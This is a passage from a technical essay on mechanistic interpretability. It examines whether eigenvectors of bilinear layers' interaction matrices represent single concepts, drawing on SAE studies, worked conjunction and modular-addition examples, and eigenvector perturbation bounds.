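An eigenvector can respond to several unrelated things even if it looks like a digit and influences the model's answers. Checking for this requires a definition of monosemanticity that fits an activation of λ(v·x)². An SAE feature is strongly active only when the input extends far enough in one direction, whereas an eigenvector's activation is large whenever v·x is far from zero, whatever its sign. With an eigenvalue of 4, for example, the activation exceeds 1 when v·x is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

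*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) treats an SAE feature as monosemantic if the inputs with sufficiently large activations share a coherent property. By this test, an eigenvector is monosemantic only if all the inputs in both regions, above 0.5 and below −0.5, have one concept in common. Researchers still have to choose the threshold, the inputs to examine and what counts as one concept.

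### Activation, alignment and removal

Three tests bear on whether an eigenvector is monosemantic, and they can disagree.

The activation test applies the definition directly by examining the inputs that activate the eigenvector most strongly. For SAE features, researchers often automate this by having one language model write an explanation based on strongly activating examples and another use the explanation to predict the activation on new inputs. The result depends on which new inputs are used. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text would probably mention neither, so testing on it would not reveal that an explanation covering only Socrates is incomplete.

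The alignment test measures the cosine similarity between the eigenvector and a feature direction known from another source, ignoring the sign because an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. In the target-image task, the known direction was the target itself. Zhang and Wang point out that researchers can check monosemanticity directly only when they know the true concepts, as in synthetic data. For a language model, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence.

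The removal test deletes the eigenvector and checks whether only one concept is affected. One version subtracts λvvᵀ from the interaction matrix, which changes the output along u by exactly λ(v·x)² and leaves every other output unchanged. This adds little to the activation test, except that it shows when the change is large enough to alter the model's answer. A stricter version erases the eigenvector from the input, replacing x with x − (v·x)v. This changes the output along u by the same amount, because the matrix's other eigenvectors are perpendicular to v, but it can also change other outputs.

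In the example about adversarial masks, the eigenvectors were (1, 0) for the digit 3 and (0.6, 0.8) for the digit 8. If both have an eigenvalue of 1, the input (1, 0) adds 1 to the logit for 3 and 0.36 to the logit for 8, and erasing the input's first coordinate removes both contributions. An eigenvector that detected 3s perfectly could therefore fail the stricter removal test because the matrix for 8 uses an overlapping direction.

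The tests can give different results for the same eigenvector. The three inputs that most strongly activate the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s, so judging by those images, it passes the activation test as a detector of 4s. But it fails the removal test for 4s, because subtracting its term from the matrix for 1 would only lower the logit for 1. That could make the model misclassify 1s, but not 4s that it previously got right.

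### How finely to divide concepts

Each of these tests depends on a list of concepts. An eigenvector that responds to 1s at any slant represents one concept if the list consists of digits, but several if left-leaning and right-leaning 1s are separate entries. Zhang and Wang therefore define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail.

If SAEs found the features a model uses, their dictionaries could provide this list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs do this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further).

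One test of completeness inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Some of these features improved the smaller SAEs' reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs had been missing information. Others overlapped with features the smaller SAEs already had.

To test atomicity, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, Germany, famous people and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts explained only about 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so they do not fully account for the original features.

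Leask and colleagues attribute SAE features that combine several concepts to the pressure on SAEs to use few features at a time. In their example, a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. Their experiments covered only two language models, and they leave open whether canonical features exist.

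SAEs don't learn a unique set of features either. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it matched the same feature in the other SAE by both input weights and output weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, with about 32,000 features, 42% were. Many of the unmatched features still had good explanations, so they weren't just noise.

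This weakens the alignment test for language models, because an eigenvector could closely match a feature from one SAE and have no match in another trained on the same data. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, than between ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty. Pearce and colleagues used TopK SAEs, though those for their smallest language model had only 2,048 features, and smaller SAEs tend to agree more.

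More recent evidence suggests that some features are stable. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of many sizes on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with about 131,000. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew, then returned when it grew further. Their theory is that SAEs first recover the features most common in the data, and that larger SAEs add rarer ones. Stable common features are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's findings, since large dictionaries also contain many rare features on which two training runs can disagree. Until someone repeats the test on the MLP layers of language models, a match with a feature that recurs across several SAEs is better evidence than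 a match with a feature from just one.

### Both poles must mean the same thing

An eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and to its exact opposite, so it can be monosemantic only if both represent the same concept or if real inputs only ever contain one of them.

In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues describe the second positive eigenvector for the digit 1, whose poles differ: its positive regions show a 1 at one slant, and its negative regions show a 1 at another. They call this polysemanticity and attribute it to the squared dot product. The eigenvector could still pass the activation test if the concept is the digit, since both poles represent 1s. Training a classifier encourages the poles to agree in this way. If one pole matched 1s and the other matched 7s, a positive eigenvalue would raise the logit for 1 on images of 7s, and something else would have to cancel the error.

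Having two poles is sometimes an advantage. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* notes that quadratic functions suit concepts that a model stores in both directions along a line, whereas a standard SAE would need two features for such a concept. The target-image task is another case where two poles are an advantage.

There is no such assurance in a middle layer of a language model. In their small language model, Pearce and colleagues found two SAE features that are active on negations such as "not" and "never". One makes words like "good" more likely to come next, and the other does the same for words like "bad". The SAE writes these two features in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975. An eigenvector along this line in a later layer would pass the alignment test with either feature, but it would respond to both and so fail the activation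 test, unless we counted them as a single concept, such as "a negation before a word of praise or blame".

A list of the strongest inputs can leave out one of the poles. If v·x reaches 3 at one pole and only −2 at the other, the largest activations are 9 and 4 times the eigenvalue, so the top of the list may contain only inputs from the first pole. The main figure of the workshop paper shows three images for each eigenvector, with the sign chosen so that the positive regions resemble those images, which reveals little about the negative pole. Listing the strongest inputs separately for positive and negative values of v·x would solve this problem.

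A bias can make a layer respond differently to the two ends of a direction. If the layer computes (v·x + 1)², it gives 4 when v·x is 1 and 0 when v·x is −1. A layer without biases can also respond differently to the two ends of a direction f by multiplying f·x by g·x, where g is another direction. The sign of the product then depends on the sign of f·x, but the layer's eigenvectors no longer match the individual features.

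### Why a conjunction mixes its features

Let f and g be perpendicular feature directions of length 1, and suppose the output should be large when both features are present and zero when only one is. A bilinear layer can achieve this by computing

xᵀQx = 2(f·x)(g·x), with Q = fgᵀ + gfᵀ.

As with the single hidden unit worked out by hand, the eigenvectors are the normalised sum and difference of the two directions: (f + g)/√2 with an eigenvalue of 1, and (f − g)/√2 with an eigenvalue of −1. All other eigenvalues are zero. The contributions for some simple inputs are:

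| Input | From (f + g)/√2 | From (f − g)/√2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | ½ | −½ | 0 |
| g | ½ | −½ | 0 |
| f + g | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| f − g | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The layer acts as a perfect AND for features that are either present or absent, and its spectrum has the lowest rank possible for an AND of two perpendicular features. Yet neither eigenvector is f or g; each has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with f and, up to sign, with g. When only f is present, both eigenvectors are active and their contributions cancel, so the output is zero.

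The same problem arises whenever features interact. If f is an eigenvector, then Qf = λf, so gᵀQf = λ(g·f) = 0 for every g perpendicular to f. Since gᵀQf measures how strongly f and g interact, a feature direction can be an eigenvector only if it doesn't interact with anything perpendicular to it. Weak interactions shift the eigenvector only slightly. If Q has an entry of 1 for f with itself, 0.25 for f with g and 0 for g with itself, the top eigenvector is about 13 degrees from f. If the entry for f with g is also 1, the angle grows to about 32 degrees. The eigendecomposition therefore recovers features well when each contributes to the output independently, and less well when the output depends on combinations of them.

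The three tests give different results for the positive eigenvector of the AND. It passes the activation test if every feature has a strength of 0 or 1, because any threshold between ½ and 2 selects only inputs with both features, and the concept would be "f together with g". It fails that test if f can have a strength of 2, because f alone then also produces an activation of 2. It also fails the removal test, because removing it not only lowers the output for f + g from 2 to 0 but also changes the output for either feature alone from 0 to −½.

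The result of the alignment test depends on the size of the SAE. Let f stand for "blue" and g for "square", and suppose the eigenvector lies along (f + g)/√2. It matches neither feature well in an SAE that has separate features for colours and shapes, but it perfectly matches the feature for blue squares in a larger SAE if that feature lies along (f + g)/√2, even though the bilinear layer's weights are the same.

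The other eigenvector is harder to defend as a single concept because it contrasts the two features instead of combining them. Peng and colleagues describe a similar problem with vocabularies. Someone who usually sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree", but would then need another word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own. They argue that sparse dictionaries tend not to contain such words because separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" allow shorter descriptions. The eigendecomposition does not optimize for short descriptions. It represents the simple input f as an equal mixture of the two eigenvectors.

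### The negation circuit

Pearce and colleagues found a real example of such a conjunction in the fourth layer of their six-layer language model. The layer computes a feature they call "not-good", which is active on negations and makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. They took this feature as the output direction and used a second SAE to find features in the layer's input. The 15 strongest interactions looked like an AND, because features for negations interacted strongly with features that promote negative words, while interactions within each kind were negligible. A strong output therefore requires both kinds of feature. One feature that promotes positive words interacted with the negation features in the opposite direction.

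The paper describes the group of features marked by blue squares inconsistently, first as promoting negative words and later as positive. The first description must be right if the circuit works as explained, because the negation is supposed to reverse a negative prediction. The first description also fits the figure's symbols, since the feature that promotes positive words has its own.

The circuit's two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, are close to the equal and opposite pair of an ideal AND. Suppose the circuit combined only two perpendicular features and its eigenvectors were exactly their normalised sum and difference. Either feature alone would then contribute 0.31 through one eigenvector and −0.33 through the other, for a total of −0.02. Both features together would give 1.24. Pearce and colleagues describe the same cancellation when they project the features onto the eigenvectors.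 A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, and adding a negation strongly activates the one with the positive eigenvalue.

The eigenvectors might still have their own, more specific meanings. If positive and negative sentiment point in opposite directions in the input, the positive eigenvector responds most to a negation in a negative context, and the negative eigenvector to a negation in a positive context. But each would also respond to sentiment without negation, about a quarter as strongly in the idealised calculation. Someone who looked only at the strongest inputs would miss this weaker response.

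The two eigenvectors together approximate the not-good feature fairly well. Pearce and colleagues report a correlation of 0.66 with its activation, or 0.76 on only the inputs where the feature is active. Even the higher correlation corresponds to only about 58% of the variance. The circuit was cherry-picked, so it is evidence that trained models can contain such conjunctions, but not of how common they are.

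### The eigenvectors for "swim"

In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues looked more directly at whether eigenvectors in a language model are monosemantic. They trained a single-layer transformer on TinyStories and studied how its bilinear layer predicts the word "swim". When they used the output direction for "swim" alone, some eigenvectors responded to grammar that would suit almost any verb, such as "love to". They therefore subtracted the average direction for nine other verbs, including "run", "climb" and "eat". An eigenvector's apparent meaning thus depends partly on which output direction researchers choose.

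With the new output direction, the inputs that most strongly activated each eigenvector mostly seemed to share one theme. One positive eigenvector responded to sentences about aquatic animals. A negative one responded to water that people don't swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. The strongest negative eigenvector responded to words related to swimming, but it made "swim" less likely. Pearce and colleagues suggest that this eigenvector cancels simpler predictions that other parts of the model make, and they saw the same pattern for other output words.

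The top positive eigenvector was an exception. It responded both to the phrase "love to" and to people putting on clothes, where "swim" would be the start of "swimsuit". Both contexts involved a pool or being near water, so one could call the shared concept "about to swim or dress for it", but Pearce and colleagues call the eigenvector somewhat polysemantic. If v·x has opposite signs in the two contexts, the eigenvector responds to both because squaring the dot product removes the sign, and splitting the inputs by sign would separate the meanings. The direction itself mixes them if the sign is the same in both.

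Counting how many eigenvectors look monosemantic is a poor way to judge the method, because the exception in this case was the positive eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Zhang and Wang found a similar pattern in hundreds of SAEs, where the features that contributed most to the total activation were systematically less interpretable. They recommend giving such features more weight in an evaluation, which would make sense for eigenvectors too.

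The evidence from "swim" consists only of strongly activating inputs for one small model, and Pearce and colleagues did not test alignment or removal.

### Reading eigenvectors together

Pearce and colleagues write in the longer paper that there are "no guarantees the eigenvectors will be monosemantic". In the workshop paper, they say that the eigendecomposition will not be enough on its own to derive monosemantic features from weights, and suggest combining it with other methods, such as dictionary learning. Besides the two poles, they mention the requirement that eigenvectors be orthogonal and the sparsity of language data as likely causes of mixing.

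They also suggest a defence of the method, which is that some eigenvectors may make sense only in combination with others that are active at the same time. For a single conjunction this works very well. Write a and b for the dot products of the input with the positive and negative eigenvectors, and p and −q for their eigenvalues. The output is then a difference of two squares, which factorises:

pa² − qb² = (√p a + √q b)(√p a − √q b).

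Each factor measures the input along one direction. For the ideal AND, these directions are f and g, so both features can be recovered from the pair of eigenvectors. Apart from scale and order, there is only one way to write the output as a product of two such measurements. For the negation circuit's eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66, the two directions are about 92 degrees apart, as expected if sentiment and negation had roughly perpendicular directions. Measuring how well these two directions align with the SAE features for sentiment and negation would test this interpretation.

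*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* goes further and treats a quadratic function with several eigenvectors as one feature. In its terms, adding the squares along two directions can detect a conjunction, while subtracting one from the other detects the first direction without the second. In its visualisations of the language model Qwen 3.5, one feature is positive on "for instance" and "for example" and negative on "for" in other contexts. These visualisations are hand-picked too, but they show how a group of eigenvectors can have a clear meaning together.

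This defence implies that the individual eigenvector is not always the right unit of meaning. It also weakens part of the method's appeal, which was being able to interpret each eigenvector's contribution on its own. In the AND, the contributions of ½ and −½ from f alone are arithmetically correct, but they explain the output only when added together.

Researchers also need to know which eigenvectors belong together. This is obvious when there is one positive and one negative outlier, but when the same output contains two conjunctions, factorising no longer gives a unique answer. Suppose the output is (f₁·x)(g₁·x) + (f₂·x)(g₂·x), where the four directions are perpendicular. Replacing f₁ and f₂ with (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2, and doing the same to g₁ and g₂, leaves the output unchanged for every input. If f₁ and f₂ represent unrelated concepts, both new directions mix them, and researchers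 can't identify the original pair from this interaction matrix alone.

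## How orthogonality, near-equal eigenvalues and sparse features mix concepts

In an AND, the eigenvectors mix two features because the layer multiplies one by the other. Eigenvectors can also mix features that don't interact. Suppose each feature simply adds its own square to the output, so that

Q = s₁f₁f₁ᵀ + s₂f₂f₂ᵀ + …,

where each f is a feature direction of length 1 and each s is the strength of its contribution. If the feature directions are perpendicular and their strengths all differ, this is already the eigendecomposition, and the eigenvectors are the features. But features may overlap, their strengths may be nearly equal, or training may merge several of them into a single square. The output direction may also combine several concepts before anyone decomposes the matrix.

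### Features that are not perpendicular

Suppose two feature directions lie in a plane, f at 0° and g at 60°, and the output is 2(f·x)² + (g·x)². The interaction matrix Q = 2ffᵀ + ggᵀ has rows (2.25, 0.43) and (0.43, 0.75). Its eigenvalues are 2.37 and 0.63, and its eigenvectors lie at 15° and 105°. The top eigenvector closely matches f, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, but g is 45° from both eigenvectors, so neither represents it.

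| Input | From the eigenvector at 15° | From the eigenvector at 105° | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2.21 | 0.04 | 2.25 |
| g | 1.18 | 0.32 | 1.50 |

The top eigenvector responds to g more than half as strongly as it does to f. The other eigenvector responds mainly to g but supplies only about a fifth of the output that g produces. Pearce and colleagues warn in the workshop paper that orthogonality could split a feature among several eigenvectors, as happens here. This splitting is not visible in the spectrum, since its effective rank is only 1.5.

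How far the eigenvectors turn depends on how much the features overlap and how much their strengths differ. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. With strengths of 2 and 1, this overlap turns the top eigenvector away from f by only about 2°. With equal strengths, the same overlap mixes the features completely. The eigenvectors then point along f + g and f − g, as they do for an AND, and their eigenvalues are 1.04 and 0.96.

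Superposition makes some overlap unavoidable. For example, three features in a plane, 120° apart and each with strength 1, give a matrix with two eigenvalues of 1.5. The output is 1.5 times the squared length of the input, and every direction in the plane is an eigenvector. Any other three evenly spaced features of the same strength would give the same matrix, so the original three can't be identified from it.

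Still, superposition in the model as a whole doesn't necessarily affect a particular output, because only the features that the output uses enter its interaction matrix. If it uses just one feature, f, then Q = sffᵀ and the top eigenvector is exactly f, however many other features overlap with f elsewhere in the model. When an output uses more features, more pairs can overlap (one pair for two features, 1,225 for fifty), and the features' strengths are more likely to be close together. This supports Pearce and colleagues' expectation in the longer paper that orthogonality will limit interpretability most when the spectrum is high-rank, though they do not test it.

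Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue more optimistically in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* that bilinear layers naturally keep separate components apart. They analyse gradient descent with very small steps and small starting weights, using the squared difference between Q and a target matrix as the loss. They write the target as a sum of perpendicular components and assume that the learned matrix lines up with them early in training. Under this assumption, each component's learned strength moves towards its target value at a rate that doesn't depend on the other components.

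These components come from a matrix decomposition of the target, and when the target is symmetric they are its eigenvectors. For the target 2ffᵀ + ggᵀ, the eigenvectors point at 15° and 105°. The theorem implies that the layer would learn these two mixtures of f and g independently of each other, starting with the one at 15°, and would never represent f or g alone. It guarantees that the layer learns concepts separately only if the concepts are perpendicular.

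Experiments by Nema and colleagues fit this reading. In one, they trained models with 32 inputs on the sum of two products, then continued training on the second product alone. When the two products used perpendicular directions, the bilinear model dropped the first and left the second unchanged. In a harder test, the input had three parts and the output was x₁ᵀAx₂ + x₂ᵀBx₃, so both terms used the middle part. Many of the bilinear model's hidden units became inactive, and the rest specialised in one term or the other. By deleting units, they could remove nearly all of the first term and keep more than 90% of the performance on the second.

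That result concerns hidden units, but the eigenvectors of the same layer could be much less specialised. Suppose two hidden units separately compute the terms (a·x₁)(b·x₂) and (c·x₂)(d·x₃), where a, b, c and d are unit vectors. If b and c are not orthogonal, every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue gives equal weight to a and d, and so involves both terms.

The evidence for this kind of mixing in trained image models is only suggestive. The first two positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 both detect its top stroke, at different heights. Pearce and colleagues compare them to Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that detect edges. Strokes at neighbouring heights overlap, so plain templates of them could not be perpendicular, but alternating positive and negative stripes allow the eigenvectors to be perpendicular. However, the principal axes of the class would produce similar stripes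 even if the model had no separate features for the two heights. A clearer test would be to train a bilinear layer on known features 60° apart and check whether its eigenvectors match the calculated directions.

### Eigenvalues that are nearly equal

Eigenvectors can also mix perpendicular features if the features' strengths are almost the same. Suppose a matrix has two features along the coordinate axes, with eigenvalues of 1 and 1.02. Changing the off-diagonal entries from 0 to 0.01 barely moves the eigenvalues, to about 0.996 and 1.024, but turns the eigenvectors by 22.5°. If the eigenvalues had been 1 and 2, the same change would have turned the eigenvectors by about 0.6°.

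A different random seed or some extra training could easily change an interaction matrix by 1%. This would hardly affect the layer's output, but an eigenvector that had matched one feature would now contain a substantial part of the other.

The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far an eigenvector can turn. In words, the sine of the angle is at most the size of the change divided by the gap between that eigenvector's eigenvalue and the others. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* compares this to a signal-to-noise ratio, with *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) treating the gap as the signal and the change as the noise. In symbols, if Q changes to Q + E and an eigenvector turns by an angle θ, then

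sin θ ≤ ‖E‖/δ.

Here ‖E‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of E, and δ is the distance from the eigenvector's original eigenvalue to the nearest of the other eigenvalues after the change. In the example, the bound for the top eigenvector is about 0.41. The eigenvectors turn by 22.5°, which has a sine of 0.38, close to the bound.

δ depends on eigenvalues from both matrices. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) derives a version that needs only the gap in the original matrix, but its bound has an extra factor of two. For eigenvalues of 1 and 2, this version limits the sine of the angle to 0.02, or slightly more than 1°. For eigenvalues of 1 and 1.02, the limit is 1, which every angle satisfies.

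Both bounds describe the worst case. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (Tran and Vu, 2025) gives a bound that is efficient when the change is uncorrelated with the original matrix. As a rough example, if E is a random symmetric 512-by-512 matrix with ‖E‖ = 0.01, the entry that links two given eigenvectors is typically only about 0.0002. Eigenvectors with eigenvalues of 1 and 1.02 would then turn towards each other by about 0.6° instead of 22.5°. Near-equal eigenvalues are therefore most likely to cause mixing when the gap is extremely small or the change is systematic, as it might be between two models trained with different settings.

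The gap also depends on the eigenvalues' signs. The negation circuit's two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, are similar in absolute value but 1.28 apart, so a small change would not mix their eigenvectors with each other.

Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues can be individually unstable even when the plane they span is stable. The theorem of Yu and colleagues also limits how far the plane can tilt, based on the gap between the group's eigenvalues and all the others. If the remaining eigenvalues in the example are 0.2 or lower, a change of size 0.01 can tilt the plane by at most about 2°. When two eigenvalues are exactly equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane are valid eigenvectors. Every such pair makes the same joint contribution, which is the eigenvalue times the squared length of the input's projection onto the plane.

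For digit classifiers, the agreement between training runs suggests that the leading eigenvalues are far enough apart to keep their eigenvectors stable. But an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 corresponds to an angle of roughly 26° to 37°, and Pearce and colleagues don't report whether eigenvectors with close eigenvalues agree less than others. Work on bilinear autoencoders found a stable subspace whose components disagree, as the theorem would predict for close eigenvalues, but didn't establish that close eigenvalues were the cause.

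### Modular addition

Symmetric tasks can make eigenvalues exactly equal. In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. Trained networks often solve this with waves. For each frequency k they use, they add cos(ω(a + b − c)) to the logit of each possible answer c, where ω = 2πk/p. This term is largest when c is correct, and adding several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out more clearly.

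The input usually consists of two lists of p numbers, all zero except for a 1 at position a in the first list and at position b in the second. For the answer c = 0, the wave is

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb.

A bilinear layer can compute this directly, because each term multiplies a linear measurement of the first list by a linear measurement of the second. The four measurements use perpendicular directions of equal length, so each product has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. For a single frequency, the two products together give the interaction matrix two eigenvalues of p/4 and two of −p/4. For other answers, the waves shift along the lists but the eigenvalues stay the same.

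The two positive eigenvalues belong to a plane. Every direction in it is a wave cos(ωa − φ) over the first list combined with a wave cos(ωb + φ) over the second, for some phase φ, and all phases have the same eigenvalue. An eigenvector with phase φ contributes

cos²(ω(a + b)/2) · cos²(ω(a − b)/2 − φ).

The second factor depends on a − b, which is irrelevant to the task. The other eigenvector in the plane has a phase 90° greater, so its second factor is the squared sine of the same angle. Adding the two eigenvectors' contributions leaves cos²(ω(a + b)/2), which does not depend on a − b. The two eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues similarly add up to −sin²(ω(a + b)/2), so the total is cos(ω(a + b)).

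Each eigenvector responds more strongly to number pairs with certain differences, but those differences depend on its phase, which is arbitrary. A tiny change in the weights could select a different phase. Someone who studied one eigenvector by itself might therefore look for a purpose that the pattern doesn't have. The meaningful unit is the frequency, which corresponds to two planes and not to any single direction.

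A layer that solved the task perfectly, outputting exactly 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other, would be even more ambiguous. Each interaction matrix would have p eigenvalues of ½ and p of −½. Waves of every frequency form one valid set of eigenvectors. Another set has a pair of eigenvectors for each combination of a and b that gives the answer. The same matrix could therefore suggest that the layer uses waves or that it has memorised a table, depending on which set is chosen.

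Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a single bilinear layer with 226 inputs and 64 hidden units on this task, using p = 113. They trained it on 60% of the 12,769 possible number pairs. The model soon answered the training examples correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs jumped from chance to perfect only later, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Its frequencies settled even later, near the end of training, when the loss also reached its lowest level.

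They tracked the frequencies and the similarity between saved versions of the model but did not report eigenvectors or eigenvalues. The pattern of two positive and two negative eigenvalues is therefore only predicted by the calculation, and the biases and normalisation layers in their model could disturb it. With 64 hidden units, an interaction matrix can have at most 128 nonzero eigenvalues, which at four per frequency is enough for 32 of the 56 possible frequencies. If the prediction is right, two training runs that settle on the same frequency should produce the same planes for it but different eigenvectors within them.

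Whether the planes of different frequencies also mix depends on how many frequencies a model uses and how similar their strengths are. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes a recurrent network in which six frequencies carried most of the signal, and the singular vectors of the output layer separated them, each belonging to a specific frequency. The bilinear models of Nema and colleagues, trained with p = 97, spread their power more widely. Their frequency spectrum had an entropy of about 3.5, equivalent to about 33 components of equal power, compared with 97 in the ideal solution. With that many components, some are likely to have very similar strengths, so eigenvectors could combine waves of different frequencies.

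### Features that rarely occur together

A handwritten digit fills much of its image, so its strokes usually appear together. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues imagine a dataset where each digit occupies only one quadrant of the image, and predict that single eigenvectors would then contain features for all four quadrants. They expect the same problem in language models, since any one text contains only a few of the many possible words and contexts. They didn't run the experiment or work out a mechanism, but weight decay could be one.

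Let f₁, f₂, f₃ and f₄ be perpendicular feature directions of length 1, such as the same stroke in each quadrant. Exactly one is present at a time, with a strength of 1, and the output should be 1 whichever it is. A layer could detect them with four separate squares, (f₁·x)² + (f₂·x)² + (f₃·x)² + (f₄·x)², or with a single square, ((f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄)·x)², which also equals 1 for each feature. The matrix for the single square has one nonzero eigenvalue, 4, and its eigenvector weights all four features equally.

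When weight decay acts on all three weight matrices, a hidden unit of strength s adds at least 3s^(2/3) to the penalty. The merged solution needs one unit of strength 4, and the separate solution needs four units of strength 1.

| Solution | Rank | Weight-decay penalty | Output when two features occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate squares | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Two squares, each of a pair | 2 | 9.5 | 2 or 4 |
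| One square of the sum | 1 | 7.6 | 4 |

No solution that gives the right outputs has a lower penalty than the merged one. A unit's outputs for the four features can add up to at most its strength, so the units' strengths must total at least 4. The penalty is lowest when a single unit has all of that strength.

The merged solution gives the wrong output when two features occur together. If each should add 1 to the output, the correct value is 2, but the square of the sum is 4. Suppose a fraction q of the inputs contain two of the features, and the total loss is the mean squared error plus η times the weight-decay penalty. Merging adds 4q to the error and lowers the weight-decay term by about 4.4η, so the fully merged solution has a lower loss than the fully separate one when q is below about 1.1η. If the features never occur together, merging gives the lower loss with any amount of weight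 decay.

The pressure towards low rank can therefore produce polysemantic eigenvectors. The top eigenvector would respond to four unrelated things, even though the result would look like an ideal case for the method, with one large eigenvalue and an eigenvector that predicts the output perfectly on the training data.

This calculation relies on trainable output weights. If they are fixed at 1, the penalty is proportional to the nuclear norm, which is 4 for all three solutions, so weight decay doesn't favor merging. But the separate solution could still have mixed eigenvectors, because its four eigenvalues are equal, which makes (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄)/2 as valid an eigenvector as f₁. Pictures that show all four quadrants would therefore not prove that the layer had merged its features. The number of large eigenvalues would distinguish the two cases, since the merged solution has one and the separate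 solution has four.

A shortage of hidden units can have a similar effect to weight decay. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied a quadratic network that has to reproduce a weighted sum of squared features, Σᵢvᵢxᵢ², but has fewer hidden units than there are features. If Wᵢ is the vector of weights from feature i to the hidden units, the expected squared error is

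(k − 1)Σᵢ(|Wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2Σᵢ≠ⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

Here the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and k is their kurtosis, the average of their fourth power. Kurtosis is high when a feature is usually absent and occasionally strong. The first sum measures how well the network represents each feature's own contribution. The second measures what Scherlis and colleagues call hallucinated correlations, which are products of two features that appear in the network's output but not in the target. The surplus that turned an output of 2 into 4 is an example.

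They show that features share dimensions only if their kurtosis, k, is above 3, the value for a Gaussian variable. At 3 or below, the best solution represents the most important features fully and ignores the rest. For example, with four equally important features and one hidden unit, representing one feature and ignoring the others gives an error of 3(k − 1), while sharing the unit equally gives 24(k − 1)/(k + 5). Both errors are 6 when k is 3. If each feature is absent from 95% of the inputs and otherwise takes one of two opposite values, k is 20, and the error is 57 for the dedicated unit and about 18 for the shared one.

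The digit classifiers had hundreds of hidden units and needed only a few eigenvectors per digit, so a shortage of this kind is unlikely to explain mixing in them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that polysemanticity can arise without such a shortage, as an incidental effect of sparse regularisation or noise in the neurons.

In trained models, the eigenvector for the digit 1 whose two poles show different slants is consistent with merging, because no image contains a 1 at both slants. If the two slants were perpendicular features, one square of their difference would detect both with a penalty of 4.8, compared with 6 for two separate squares. The top eigenvector for "swim" is also consistent with merging. Neither case shows that weight decay was responsible. The images of 1s alone could produce the first pattern, because slant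 is one of the main ways 1s vary.

There is also some evidence against merging in digit classifiers. When Pearce and colleagues increased the weight decay, the effective rank fell but the eigenvectors changed little. This would be expected if the strokes in a digit usually occur together, since merging them would then cause large errors. The quadrant dataset would be a better test, particularly if researchers varied both the weight decay and the share of images with two filled quadrants. If weight decay causes the merging, several large eigenvalues should replace the single one as that share increases.

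### Output directions that combine several concepts

If the output direction u is a mixture of two directions, its interaction matrix is the same mixture of their two matrices. Suppose one direction reads out (f·x)² and another reads out (g·x)², with f and g again 60° apart. Each matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, whose eigenvector is the feature itself, f or g. If u combines the two directions equally, the top eigenvector of its matrix lies halfway between f and g, 30° from each, and has a cosine similarity of 0.87 to both.

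Subtracting one output direction from another also moves the eigenvectors. The matrix ffᵀ − ggᵀ has eigenvalues of 0.87 and −0.87, with eigenvectors at −15° and 75°. The eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue lies 15° from f, on the side away from g, so it detects what distinguishes f from g, not exactly f.

Mixing output directions does no harm if they depend on the same input feature, because when their matrices are all multiples of ffᵀ, so is any linear combination of them. This helps explain why Pearce and colleagues got clearer eigenvectors for "swim" by subtracting the average direction for nine other verbs. The average preserves whatever the nine verbs have in common, such as a preceding "love to", but reduces anything specific to one verb to a ninth of its strength, so subtracting it should remove mostly shared grammar.

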